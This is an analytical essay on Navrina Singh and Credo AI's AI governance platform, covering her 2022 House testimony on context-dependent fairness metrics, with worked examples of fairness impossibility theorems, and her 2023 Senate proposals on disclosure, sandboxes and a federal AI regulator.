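# Navrina Singh on AI Governance Tools and Regulation

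## Who Navrina Singh is and how Credo AI's governance software works

Navrina Singh is the founder and chief executive of Credo AI, which sells software for governing artificial intelligence. She worked on products at the chip maker Qualcomm and at Microsoft before founding the company in March 2020. In 2022 she was among the first members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US President.

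*Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh* (2022), submitted to a House subcommittee that September, says she started Credo AI with one goal, "to enable organizations to deliver Responsible AI (RAI) at scale". She uses "Responsible AI" to mean human-centred AI that is performant, fair, transparent, safe and secure, privacy-preserving and auditable. The company's entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools, *Credo AI Responsible AI Governance Platform*, describes obstacles to that goal. It says data scientists resist governance because compliance tests take time they would rather spend building models. It also says that when each team assesses its systems in its own way, the results can't be compared and governance staff have to start afresh with every new system.

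AI governance means the policies, roles, checks and records an organisation uses to decide how its people may build and use AI, and to show that it followed those decisions. A well-known American template is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. Its four functions are *govern*, *map*, *measure* and *manage*. Governing means setting policies and assigning responsibility, and it runs through the other three. Mapping establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring tests and tracks those risks, and managing ranks them and acts on them, including by withdrawing the system if necessary. Singh used nearly the same verbs before the final version came out, testifying that Credo AI's platform helps organisations "map, measure, manage, and mitigate" AI risk.

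Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) argue in *The Unified Control Framework* that the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, cover processes across a whole organisation and are too general for the risks of a single use case. All three work at Credo AI and so have an interest in the objection, but it is a fair one. A use case is one particular application of an AI system, such as ranking job applicants, and Singh says firms should judge risk at that level. Credo AI's software is meant to help firms apply a general framework to a particular use case.

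### A résumé screener, step by step

Singh's testimony describes the software about five months after its launch, which AIwire (2022) announced in April. Suppose a hotel chain in New York wants a model that scores résumés and passes the best ones to a recruiter. The chain, its staff and its numbers are invented, but the steps it follows are Credo AI's.

The hiring manager begins by registering the use case, recording what the model is for, who owns it, where the chain will use it and whom it affects. This creates a single entry in an inventory. Singh more or less takes the inventory for granted in her testimony. Credo AI emphasized it more in a later press release that offered its AI Registry to a wider market. In that release, its head of product, Susannah Shattuck, called visibility "the first step of governance".

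Next, the chain's governance lead and a company lawyer attach Policy Packs, Credo AI's name for sets of technical and process requirements drawn from a law, a standard or a company's own policy. One pack covers New York City's Local Law 144, which requires firms to have automated hiring tools audited for bias before using them. Another contains the chain's own hiring rules. The resulting record lists the policies that apply to this model.

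Those policies then have to become requirements that somebody can carry out. A technical requirement might be to calculate how often the model passes men and women on to the recruiter. A process requirement might be to tell candidates about the model and to name a person who can overrule it. In 2022 this step took a lot of human work. Singh told the subcommittee that Credo AI's policy staff brought in the legal requirements, while its data scientists worked with the customer to find out exactly what a model did and then wrote a technical assessment plan, which is the third record.

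The chain's data scientist now tests the model and its data. In 2022 the instrument was Credo AI Lens, an open-source package in the programming language Python. According to the OECD's *Credo AI Lens*, it offered five kinds of official assessment:

- equality of outcomes across a sensitive feature such as sex;
- fairness, including a search for other data that stand in for the sensitive feature;
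- performance, broken down by group;
- explainability, meaning which inputs weigh most in the model's scores;
- a statistical profile of the dataset.

Suppose the test set holds 600 men and 400 women, and the model passes 180 of the men and 84 of the women. The pass rate is 30% for men and 21% for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. The chain's own policy requires a ratio of at least 0.80, so the model fails.

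Lens sent results like this one back to the platform, where Credo AI calls them "evidence". The hiring manager adds evidence that testing the model can't produce, such as the notice to candidates and the recruiter's instructions for overruling a score. People still collected much of this evidence by hand years later. Eisenberg and colleagues describe a laborious process in which people read a requirement in the governance system, do the work somewhere else and come back to report it.

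The platform uses the evidence to generate governance artifacts, the documents that record how someone assessed an AI system. For the hotel chain, these are a model card, a short standard description of the model and its measured performance, and a bias report that includes the 0.70 ratio. The governance lead reads them and sends the model back. The data scientist finds that the model marks down gaps in employment, removes that input and retrains it. On the same test set, the model now passes 108 women and still passes 180 men, so the ratio of their pass rates is 0.90. The governance lead signs an approval for that version.

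Singh asks for repeated evaluation from design through use, and rejects the idea that "one point-in-time snapshot" is enough to call a system responsible. For example, if the chain starts advertising on a new job site, the applicants change and the ratio may too. The data scientist runs the tests again, and the platform produces a new dated report that the governance lead can compare with the old one.

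### What the product does now

By April 2026 Credo AI was advertising a much wider product. It still has a registry and Policy Packs, which now cover the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the security standard SOC 2. The company has added a search for "shadow AI" (tools that employees use without approval), monitoring of systems in operation, coverage of AI agents, and an AI assistant called GAIA that helps with governance tasks such as retrieving evidence and assessing risk. In April 2025 Credo AI announced that Policy Packs also powered an add-on to IBM's competing governance product, watsonx.governance. On its product page, Credo AI listed as "planned" the links that would enforce rules inside software-release pipelines and network gateways, so a person or some other system still had to apply the rules at those points.

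Credo AI no longer maintains Lens. Ecosyste.ms' *Lens by Credo AI*, a copy of the project's public record, includes a notice saying so, marks the code as archived and dates the last change to June 2024. RepositoryStats' *credo-ai / credoai_lens* also lists it as archived. Lens was the part of the system that outsiders could inspect, and its developers had listed this openness as a design aim. Anyone may still download the code, but the current product connects instead to tools developers already use, such as GitHub and MLflow.

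### How one control can serve several laws

Eisenberg and colleagues give the fullest public account of the reasoning behind this kind of software in a paper that Singh did not co-write. They drew on their experience of building the platform and expect software to automate much of what they propose, but the paper does not document the platform's code.

They observe that laws and lists of risks overlap, so a firm that answers each law separately repeats the same work under different names. Their framework therefore has a taxonomy of risks, a library of legal duties restated in plain language, and a library of 42 controls that links the two. A control is a governance action or process, such as restricting who can access a model or testing it for fairness. The taxonomy has 50 risk scenarios in 15 types, ranging from dependence on a single supplier to an AI system that pursues its own goals against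 human ones.

One control, for example, covers documentation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation, and the Colorado AI Act of 2024 and ISO/IEC 42001 have their own documentation requirements. A firm can use one process for recording its training data, system design and components to help meet all three. The same process reduces the risk that nobody can see how a system works and the risk that users trust it too much or too little. Each control is linked to between one and eight risk scenarios, with an average of 4.1. Adversarial testing, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its failures, is linked to eight.

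Controls this broad would mean little without a configuration, the paper's term for the list of concrete tasks that a control requires in a given case. The fairness-testing control requires only that a firm test for fairness. Local Law 144 adds the specific task of calculating some form of disparate impact, a gap in outcomes between groups, like the hotel chain's 0.70. If a second law required comparing error rates, the chain would add that task to its existing control. Completed tasks serve as evidence that the control is in place. The paper leaves out a precise method for choosing the right tasks, so whoever governs the use case has to choose them, which may well be the hardest part.

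The team first wrote more than 100 controls for the library, one risk at a time, then merged those that overlapped. They used Anthropic's model Claude to group similar risks and look for gaps. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the guidance for each control, and people then combined and reviewed the drafts. The team then tested the framework in two ways.

The first was a set of interviews with six, later seven, employees of an AI governance company, whom the authors elsewhere call colleagues. For the second, they broke the Colorado AI Act into separate duties and looked for a control to match each one. Every duty had a match except the one requiring firms that deploy a high-risk system to disclose any algorithmic discrimination they discover, so the authors added a 42nd control to cover it. The paper gives inconsistent totals, with 13 of 14 duties matched in the results but only twelve duties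 counted in the methods section and the appendix. The exercise shows that the library covers one statute on paper, but the authors wrote the controls, paraphrased the law and judged the matches themselves. They acknowledge that nobody has independently assessed compliance.

Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the statute on 14 May 2026, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The state senate's majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, called the old law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The change roughly tests Eisenberg and colleagues' promise that firms can invest in controls now without wasting the effort when the rules change. The new law drops the old rules for "high-risk" systems but requires transparency, documentation and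 consumer rights where automated tools materially influence important decisions. Controls for notifying consumers, sharing documents and hearing appeals should therefore carry over in large part, but the restated legal duties cite sections of a repealed act and need rewriting. On balance, this counts mildly in the framework's favour.

### Whether such tools reduce harm

If the hotel chain's governance lead had approved the first version of the model because the chain needed staff by summer, the registry entry, Policy Packs, test results and model card would all exist, and every figure in them would be correct. Women would still reach the recruiter at 70% of the rate for men. Because the records can be complete while the harm remains, evidence that governance tools work has to show that firms using a tool have fewer incidents, or smaller gaps between groups, than similar firms that don't.

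No independent study of that kind appears to exist for Credo AI's platform, partly for commercial reasons. *PASTA*, a 2026 paper that proposes an automated way to check AI systems against several policies, observes that vendors of governance platforms typically keep their implementations confidential, and that many sell only through custom contracts at prices individual researchers can't afford. This observation is about the market in general.

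The company does offer customer testimony and analysts' opinions. On its product page, Credo AI quotes Mastercard's chief data officer on managing risk "with better speed and scale than ever before" and advertises compliance ten times faster. The visible support for that figure is a customer's remark about the EU AI Act, with no explanation of how it was measured. The page also cites the research firm Forrester, which named Credo AI a leader among governance products in 2025 and gave it top marks on 12 criteria, and the magazine *Fast Company*, which ranked it sixth in applied AI in 2026. All this may help buyers compare the product with its rivals and learn how customers like it, but it is almost no help in judging whether fewer people come to harm. The OECD catalogue also includes customer stories, such as one about a recruitment start-up's compliance with Local Law 144, but the OECD states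 in a disclaimer that it has not vetted the tools listed there.

In 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed AI governance tools used or promoted mainly by governments and international bodies. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, found that more than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that scholars had shown to be problematic. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* puts the small sample at 18 tools, which would mean seven had the fault. The measures came from fairness and explainability testing, both of which Lens also performed, but the finding concerns methods in public guidance and does not evaluate Credo AI. The group has continued to call for a repeatable way to test governance tools (World Privacy Forum, *AI Governance*).

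In a larger, later review from Carnegie Mellon University, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 226 tools from the research literature. Only 36.3% had any mention of their makers checking them for usability or effectiveness, even though a hypothetical case study counted as a check. Most of the tools served designers and developers, and few served an organisation's leaders or the people affected by a system. The review left out tools available only on special request, which would tend to exclude commercial platforms.

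The most recent study, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the hotel chain's problem. It examined 12 free tools that help firms work out their duties under the Act. The researchers ran six invented scenarios, one of them about a provider of CV-screening software, through the eight questionnaire-based tools and analysed the 48 resulting reports. Many reports gave a plausible risk label without establishing the facts behind it. They covered risk classification better than data governance or cybersecurity, and their advice often repeated the legal duty when a user needed to know who should do what next. The researchers warn of "a false sense of compliance". None of the 12 tools is Credo AI's, and the study excluded paid services. Eisenberg and colleagues try to avoid merely restating legal duties by naming,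 for each control, the people best placed to act and the evidence they should produce. It is unknown whether firms that follow this guidance do any better.

Credo AI's staff concede part of this criticism. Eisenberg and colleagues write that they do not assess how far any control reduces risk, that their framework alone does not guarantee that a firm meets its obligations, and that evaluation by independent third parties "remains critical". They propose to connect controls to public databases of AI incidents and to firms' own incident records, which is the right kind of data. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), an outside paper, rates their work as the most operationally mature of its kind, but points out that a control can match the right regulation perfectly even if nobody exercises it. It promotes a rival method for checking whether controls are exercised, and recommends that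 firms use both. Credo AI has moved some way towards outside checks. In 2026 it added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and presented it as a stronger path to independent audit.

Singh's answer in her testimony was that once firms report how their systems behave, policymakers can compare approaches and benchmarks can emerge. She called reporting "the step that gets us to standards that can be enforced", and added that Credo AI had seen "firsthand" how thorough assessment and disclosure encourage responsible practice. The second claim is a vendor's account of its own customers, and she gave the subcommittee no figures for it. The first is more persuasive, because without the test nobody at the hotel chain would have known about the 0.70 or been able to send the model back. But it depends on someone reading the report and having a reason to act on it, and the software cannot provide that reason.

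## Her 2022 House testimony on context and the measurement of fairness

Singh testified to the House Subcommittee on Research and Technology on 29 September 2022. The other witnesses were Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI; Charles Isbell, dean of computing at Georgia Tech; and Jordan Crenshaw, a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby. The official transcript, the House Science Committee's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), records Singh telling members that as a girl in India who wanted to be an engineer she met resistance "for no reason other than my gender", and that this experience was the main reason she founded Credo AI.

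Singh advised organisations to assess an AI system over its whole life and to fit the tests to the industry, the application and the data. She also said the law should make them report the results, so that benchmarks can emerge.

Singh wants companies to report their test results before a standard is set, although legislators usually expect the standard to come first. Her reason is that firms that already test their systems keep the results to themselves. She writes that these firms have "no idea how their results might compare" with those of competitors, or whether outsiders would think them good or bad. She repeated the point at the hearing to Randy Feenstra, the subcommittee's senior Republican. The first lender to publish its approval rates for men and women could turn out to be the best or the worst in its industry, and it takes that risk alone. If all lenders wait, nobody learns what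 a normal result looks like. A law requiring all of them to report would prevent this.

This is a good argument for compulsory reporting, but it understates how much has to be done before reporting can start. If one bank counts withdrawn applications as refusals and another leaves them out, their figures can't be compared. Somebody therefore has to standardise the measurement first, and only the pass mark can be set later. Banks also have to know which group each applicant belongs to. Singh calls access to "compliant and comprehensive data" fundamental. Crenshaw, who disagreed with her about regulation, similarly worried that privacy rules might stop firms collecting the sensitive data they need for trustworthy AI.

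### Two tests of fairness

Singh considers an AI system fair if it does not perpetuate or amplify harmful social biases. She told the subcommittee that data scientists measure this in two main ways. Parity of outcomes means that groups receive a benefit at the same rate, and parity of performance means that the system is equally accurate for each group. She used a loan model and a cancer detector to show why neither measure suits every case. Her examples had no numbers, so the numbers below are invented.

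Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 420 of 1,000 in another. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, a ratio of 0.70, the same as for the hotel chain's first résumé model. Singh wants a credit model to confer loans "relatively equally across groups", so this one fails on parity of outcomes, though she didn't say how close the rates must be.

Suppose another model checks scans of 1,000 women and 1,000 men for breast cancer. It finds 90 of the 100 cancers among the women and 9 of the 10 among the men. It misses 10% of the cancers in each group, so by this measure it passes a test of parity of performance. It would fail a test of outcomes because it flags far more women than men, but women get breast cancer far more often, and its results should reflect that.

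Singh also thinks the choice of metric should depend on the harm each kind of mistake can do. If a cancer detector wrongly clears a patient, the patient may die, so assessors might care most about false negatives, or missed cases. For face recognition that unlocks a phone, they may care more about false positives, because a false match lets a stranger unlock it.

### Why no system can pass every test

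"Equally accurate" can mean several things. Suppose the scanner also raises a false alarm for 10 of the 900 healthy women and 11 of the 990 healthy men, or 1.1% of each. Both error rates are then the same for women and men. But 90 of the 100 women it flags have cancer, compared with 9 of the 20 men. A flag is right 90% of the time for a woman and 45% for a man, so a doctor can't treat the two flags alike.

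Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that better engineering can't generally remove this conflict. For any yes-or-no classifier, four quantities are tied together:

false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the condition, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they can't also have the same false-positive rate and the same miss rate. The last column below shows how the scanner would have to perform on men for its flags to be equally reliable for both sexes without missing more cancers.

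| | Women | Men, equal error rates | Men, equally reliable flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 11 of 990 (1.1%) | 1 of 990 (0.1%) |
| Flags that are right | 90% | 45% | 90% |

Healthy women would then get false alarms at eleven times the rate of healthy men. The builder also may not have a scanner that good for men. The builder could require a higher score before the existing scanner flags a man, but that would probably miss more of the men's cancers.

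Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Each was right by the metric it used. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce some gap in error rates between the groups.

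Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. They set three requirements. The first is calibration, so about 20% of the people in each group who score 0.2 should have the condition being predicted. The second is that people who have the condition should get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have it should too. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

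The cancer figures show why. Calibration means that a group's scores must add up to its number of cancers, 100 for the women and 10 for the men. Let *x* be the average score of healthy people and *y* the average score of people with cancer, with both averages the same for women and men. Then 900*x* + 100*y* = 100 for the women, and 990*x* + 10*y* = 10 for the men. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the scanner never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

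Parity of outcomes has the same difficulty. Suppose 600 people in the bank's first group would repay a loan, and 420 in the second. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 600 and 420, and would still fail with a ratio of 0.70. To approve 600 people in the second group, the bank would have to lend to at least 180 who won't repay. Kleinberg and colleagues show more generally that when base rates differ, equal outcomes conflict with calibration, and also with equal average scores for people who have the same true outcome unless the scores carry no information about that outcome.

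That objection to Singh's loan test assumes that the repayment figures fairly measure who deserves credit. Isbell gave the subcommittee an example of how such a measure can mislead. Courts use software that supposedly predicts whether someone will commit another crime, but it actually predicts whether the police will arrest them again and a court will convict them. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its recorded base rate rises. Past discrimination can distort credit records too, and someone who distrusts the records has a reason to insist on more equal outcomes. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the bank can't learn from the statistics how far to trust its own data.

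The theorems support Singh's claim that no single definition of fairness is sufficient. They support it better than her own examples, which could suggest that each use case has one proper test. A bank using the same model on the same applicants can pass one reasonable test and fail another. Her advice to consider the harm from mistakes does narrow the choice. For cases where one kind of error does much more harm, Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which is to keep calibration and equalise the scores only for the people whom that error would hurt. They leave open the question of when a system can achieve this.

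### Who chooses the metric

Representative Jake LaTurner, a Kansas Republican, noted that Singh wanted benchmarks for fairness but had also said no metric would fit every case, and he asked how Congress could then write meaningful regulation. Singh replied that NIST's work was a good example of how government and business could together produce context-specific standards, and that transparency reporting would help with benchmarking. When LaTurner asked what Congress could do better, she recommended metrics and reporting requirements designed around the context, and said assessors should consider the effect on the people involved.

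Her answer removes the apparent contradiction. Congress, or an agency it appoints, could set one benchmark for mortgages and another for cancer scans without claiming that either applies everywhere. But LaTurner had asked how, and she didn't name a use case to start with, a metric for it, a threshold or a body to decide. Reporting can't fill all of those gaps. If ten lenders reported approval ratios between 0.65 and 0.75, the public would know that 0.70 was typical but not whether it was acceptable. Somebody has to make that judgement, and the firms whose results are surveyed are poorly placed to judge themselves.

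Singh wants the organisation that builds a system to be "consulted" about acceptable performance metrics, and Credo AI's staff settle the exact metrics together with each customer. Involving the builder makes sense because it usually knows best what the model does and where it fails. But the builder also has a motive to prefer whichever metric its model already passes, and the theorems make it almost certain that a builder with unequal groups will have several respectable metrics to choose from. The test would become a formality if the builder made the final decision, and Singh doesn't say in her testimony who makes it when the builder and the people affected disagree.

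Isbell put more weight on the people AI affects. He told the subcommittee's chair, Haley Stevens, that the effect on "real people" is what matters and that "you have to bring those real people in" to understand it. He also wanted everyone to state the trade-offs openly so that people could decide what balance to accept. Singh agreed later in the hearing that AI needs the views of many stakeholders, so the two differ mainly in emphasis. Still, she names only the builder as someone to consult on performance metrics.

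One partial remedy is to require firms to disclose the underlying counts as well as their chosen metric. An outsider could use the numbers of correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and correct clearances in each group to calculate how often the system flags people, its two error rates and the share of flags that are right. Checking calibration would also require the individual scores. Disclosure would work well for cancer scans, where later tests reveal many of the mistakes, but less well for loans, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

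### Whether regulation was premature

Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist, asked the witnesses whether the discussion was converging. He said a credit model working on fixed data has a limited range of behaviour, while an AI agent that learns from other agents has an enormously larger one. He couldn't see how anyone would explain what such an agent might do. Isbell thought the discussion wasn't converging, because the problems grow exponentially while the solutions are only "linear", but he said people can still make progress, as they had in recent years on fairness and accountability. Singh thought convergence had begun, because NIST and others around the world had started to discuss AI in context.

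Singh and Isbell were partly answering different questions. Singh was describing growing agreement among people who write standards, which can happen even if AI is becoming harder to understand faster than they can write them. Isbell came closer to answering Foster's question. Singh's method also works best on systems like her two examples, which give yes-or-no answers that someone can later check against the truth. An agent that does many kinds of task has no single base rate or table of errors.

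When Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether American businesses would support an AI regulatory law, Crenshaw replied that "it's premature to get into prescriptive regulation", given the state of the technology. He favoured NIST's voluntary framework, but made an exception for a national privacy law. He also pointed out that a voluntary framework can have some force, because agencies can act against a company that claims to follow a guideline and doesn't. His position had changed little by May 2025, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published his statement opposing "heavy-handed regulation".

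The fairness theorems partly support Crenshaw. A 2022 law that fixed one metric for all AI systems would have been a mistake, and Singh would have opposed it too. Crenshaw's argument is weaker against the compulsory disclosure she proposed. Lawmakers who don't yet know what to prescribe have more reason to collect results, and under a voluntary scheme those results will tend to come from the firms that performed best. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether it was "naive" to expect AI standards to stay voluntary indefinitely. Tabassi replied that firms would adopt NIST's framework if they found it valuable and had helped develop it, and added that NIST is not a regulator.

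Both witnesses had a stake in whether AI was regulated, since the Chamber represents businesses that would have to comply and Credo AI sells software that would help them comply. Singh called it "a false premise" that regulation would drive American companies abroad, and cited her experience with companies that want their AI to be safe and fair. Her sample is skewed, since a company that would rather avoid governance is unlikely to hire a governance vendor.

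### Her economic evidence

Singh told the subcommittee that Responsible AI (RAI) gives companies and countries a competitive advantage, an argument she was still making in 2025. Her main evidence was a survey by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), published that month. She quoted its finding that "RAI leaders" were nearly three times as likely as other firms to see business benefits from their Responsible AI programmes.

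Stackpole gives the figures behind that ratio in *New report documents the business benefits of ‘responsible AI’*. The survey collected 1,093 responses in the spring of 2022 from organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. About 16% counted as leaders. Of these, 41% reported some measurable business benefit, compared with 14% of companies less invested in Responsible AI. In BCG's own summary, *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, Mills, Singer and colleagues give a smaller multiple, calling leaders "twice as likely" to benefit, and don't explain the difference.

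Either ratio shows an association, but the survey's design can't show much more. Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2022), in *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*, used a clustering algorithm to sort the firms by how widely they had deployed their programmes and how much the programmes covered. The respondents reported the benefits themselves. Managers at a firm with a large programme have more to credit for any success, and a reason to believe the money was well spent. Rich or well-run firms may also be more likely to build such programmes and to sell better products. To find out whether the programmes caused the benefits, researchers would need to follow similar firms over time, some that adopted a programme and some that didn't, and measure profits or sales directly.

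BCG also has a commercial interest here. Sayed (2022), introducing a regional edition of the report, discloses that BCG sponsored the research, and Mills's job at BCG includes guiding clients as they set up these programmes. The report is worded fairly carefully, stating only that leaders "appear to enjoy" clear benefits. A survey of firms also gives Congress little evidence about whether a country gains by regulating first.

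Another result from the same survey, which Singh didn't cite, is more directly about harm. Mills and colleagues report that companies that prioritised expanding their Responsible AI programme over expanding their use of AI had nearly 30% fewer AI failures. This result has the same weaknesses, and companies that put AI second may have had fewer systems that could fail. But companies without a programme may not notice their failures, which would make the true gap larger than the reported one.

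Singh's other economic example was an AI system that, she said, automatically gave women lower credit limits than men. She described a wife who got a much lower limit than her husband, although they had the same address and joint income. She didn't name the product, but the details closely match the best-known complaint about the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs underwrote. According to Reuters' *Apple card, underwriter Goldman Sachs committed no fair lending violations*, New York's financial regulator began investigating in late 2019 after a technology entrepreneur complained on social media that his limit was 20 times his wife's.

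The regulator published its findings in March 2021, eighteen months before Singh testified. Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) reports that it reviewed the underwriting data of nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or in effect. Banking Dive notes that the regulator did criticise poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, and that the companies dropped a rule making approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms. The regulator's superintendent, Linda Lacewell, also said that lending law and the use of credit scores needed modernising, according to Finextra. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, later penalised Goldman and Apple for misleading customers about interest-free purchases and refunds, not for sex discrimination.

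If Singh meant the Apple Card, she should have told the subcommittee about this finding. She presented the system as biased and said there was "no reason" for a wife to have less credit than her husband, but spouses who share an income may still have different debts and credit histories. She also did not estimate the economic loss she attributed to the bias.

The regulator had also used a different test from Singh's. It asked whether men and women with "equivalent credit characteristics" got comparable results, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*. Singh's loan test compares all applicants, whatever their credit history. If women on average had shorter credit histories or lower incomes of their own, a card could pass the regulator's test and fail hers.

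## Her 2023 Senate proposals and her seat on the National AI Advisory Committee

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators held nine AI Insight Forums in the autumn of 2023. The forum on 29 November covered transparency, explainability and copyright. Fourteen months earlier, Singh had asked the House for a law that would make firms report how their AI systems perform. Singh (2023), in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, repeated her argument that fairness depends on context and made new proposals to Congress, including what those reports should contain and who should regulate the firms.

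### What each proposal would require

Singh wanted disclosures from every layer of the industry, including foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4, on which other firms build), the infrastructure beneath them, and the applications people use. Suppose the hotel chain replaces its résumé screener with a product a software company built on GPT-4. OpenAI would describe the model and its training data, the software company would describe what it added, and the chain would report the risks of using the product to rank applicants. This split makes sense because the chain can't inspect the training data and OpenAI doesn't know who applies to the hotels.

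Each firm would also complete an algorithmic impact assessment before deploying a system. The assessment would measure performance, robustness and fairness, explain how the system reaches its results, and list its risks, "both intended and unintended". Singh called it a litmus test, but she didn't say who would read the result or whether a bad result would stop deployment.

She also thought it "essential to mandate" reports on how a company evaluates and governs its AI, before and after deployment. The most unusual item in these reports is the percentage of investment that goes to AI safety and governance. Singh did not define this percentage. If the chain spends $1 million on AI software and $50,000 on testing it, the share is 5%. If the chain also counts another $1 million for the staff and computers that run the software, the share drops to 2.5%. Because the figure measures spending, a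 firm that automated its fairness tests could test more often while its percentage fell.

Singh asked Congress to fund a federal taxonomy of risks, so that firms would describe their risks under shared headings and their reports could be compared. NIST and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, would develop it. Credo AI's staff published their own taxonomy in 2025.

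In Singh's AI assurance sandboxes, firms could test their transparency and risk controls under supervision and get feedback from regulators. They would have a "grace period" to meet new rules without immediate penalties, because Singh considered early missteps inevitable. She didn't say how long the period would last or whether firms could use the systems on real people during it. Testing the hotel chain's first model on old résumés would harm nobody, but if the chain used it on current applicants, women would lose interviews and the chain wouldn't be fined.

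Her largest request was for an independent federal agency or a Cabinet-level post with authority to regulate AI, including foundation models. It would also oversee research investment and coordinate a national AI strategy. Firms would answer to it as well as to their current regulators. She also wanted existing agencies to get more money and expertise, but doubted that they could act early enough on generative AI.

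### What the senators took up

The four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap in May 2024. It has no legal force and mostly encourages Senate committees to consider or explore policies.

| Singh, November 2023 | Senate roadmap, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Disclosures along the whole supply chain | Consider a law on public-facing transparency, with rules for particular uses where necessary |
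| Impact assessments before deployment | Work out when the law should require evaluation of models before deployment |
| Mandatory reports that include safety spending | Nothing on safety spending |
| A federal taxonomy of risks | Consider a risk regime based on what AI systems can do, and fund NIST's AI testing |
| Sandboxes with a grace period | Support sandboxes, with no mention of a grace period |
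| A new agency or Cabinet-level post | No new AI regulator; apply existing law and look for gaps |

The biggest difference is over how to judge risk. Singh wants to start from the use case. The senators noted that experts at the forums had suggested several starting points, including use cases and the computing power behind a model, but they favoured the system's capabilities. A capabilities test would draw attention to GPT-4 before anyone knew how people would use it, but it would probably miss the hotel chain's small résumé model. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the senators partly covered that case by accepting specific requirements, such as testing and explainability, for high-risk uses.

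More than 150 experts took part in the forums, so the overlap is weak evidence that Singh influenced the result. The senators also attached conditions that suited industry, saying that transparency rules shouldn't "inhibit innovation" and that the risk regime should protect proprietary information.

### When disclosure works

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, assess four common proposals for regulating AI. Disclosure requires firms to give information to the public, while registration requires them to give it to the government. Licensing requires firms to get permission before they act, and auditing is a check on what they did. The authors are mainly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, and one of them, Daniel Ho, sat on NAIAC with Singh.

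Guha and colleagues argue that disclosures work best when people can understand them, act on them and verify them. Singh's plan does fairly well on the first two, at least for companies that buy AI. She wanted standard disclosures and industry benchmarks so that buyers could compare vendors, and Guha and colleagues say disclosure can influence a decision at the time of purchase. They also expect performance results to help buyers more than descriptions of training data, which supports her report cards more than her data set cards. An applicant to the hotel chain gains much less, since she can't choose which model screens her résumé.

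Her impact assessments are harder to defend. Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can foresee a system's effects or judge how likely and how important they will be. They would rather have firms report harmful incidents as they occur, under a system like the one American drug regulators use for medicines. Singh didn't propose incident reporting, but it would complement her assessments well, because the hotel chain can measure a pass rate in advance but can't easily predict what its recruiters will do with the scores.

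Verification is the weakest part of her plan. Guha and colleagues compare AI disclosures with food labels, which American regulators had largely stopped checking by random sampling. A federal watchdog concluded in the 1990s that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend mostly on the food industry. The government has also struggled to report on its own AI. After a 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition, which it declined to classify as AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Year 1 Report* (2023) reports that 13 of 23 large agencies with a significant use of AI in 2020 published no inventory. Singh was a member of the committee when it published the report, six months before she recommended mandatory disclosure to the Senate.

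The other three approaches also have problems. A registration rule must specify which models to register, and an easy criterion such as size may not track risk. Licensing needs standards that hold across all applications, which Guha and colleagues consider hard to write, and it may protect large companies from smaller rivals. They are more hopeful about independent audits, though these are expensive and the auditor may want to please the client. Their remedies include pooling auditors' pay, restricting what else auditors can sell to the firms they audit, and creating an oversight body like the one for auditors of listed companies.

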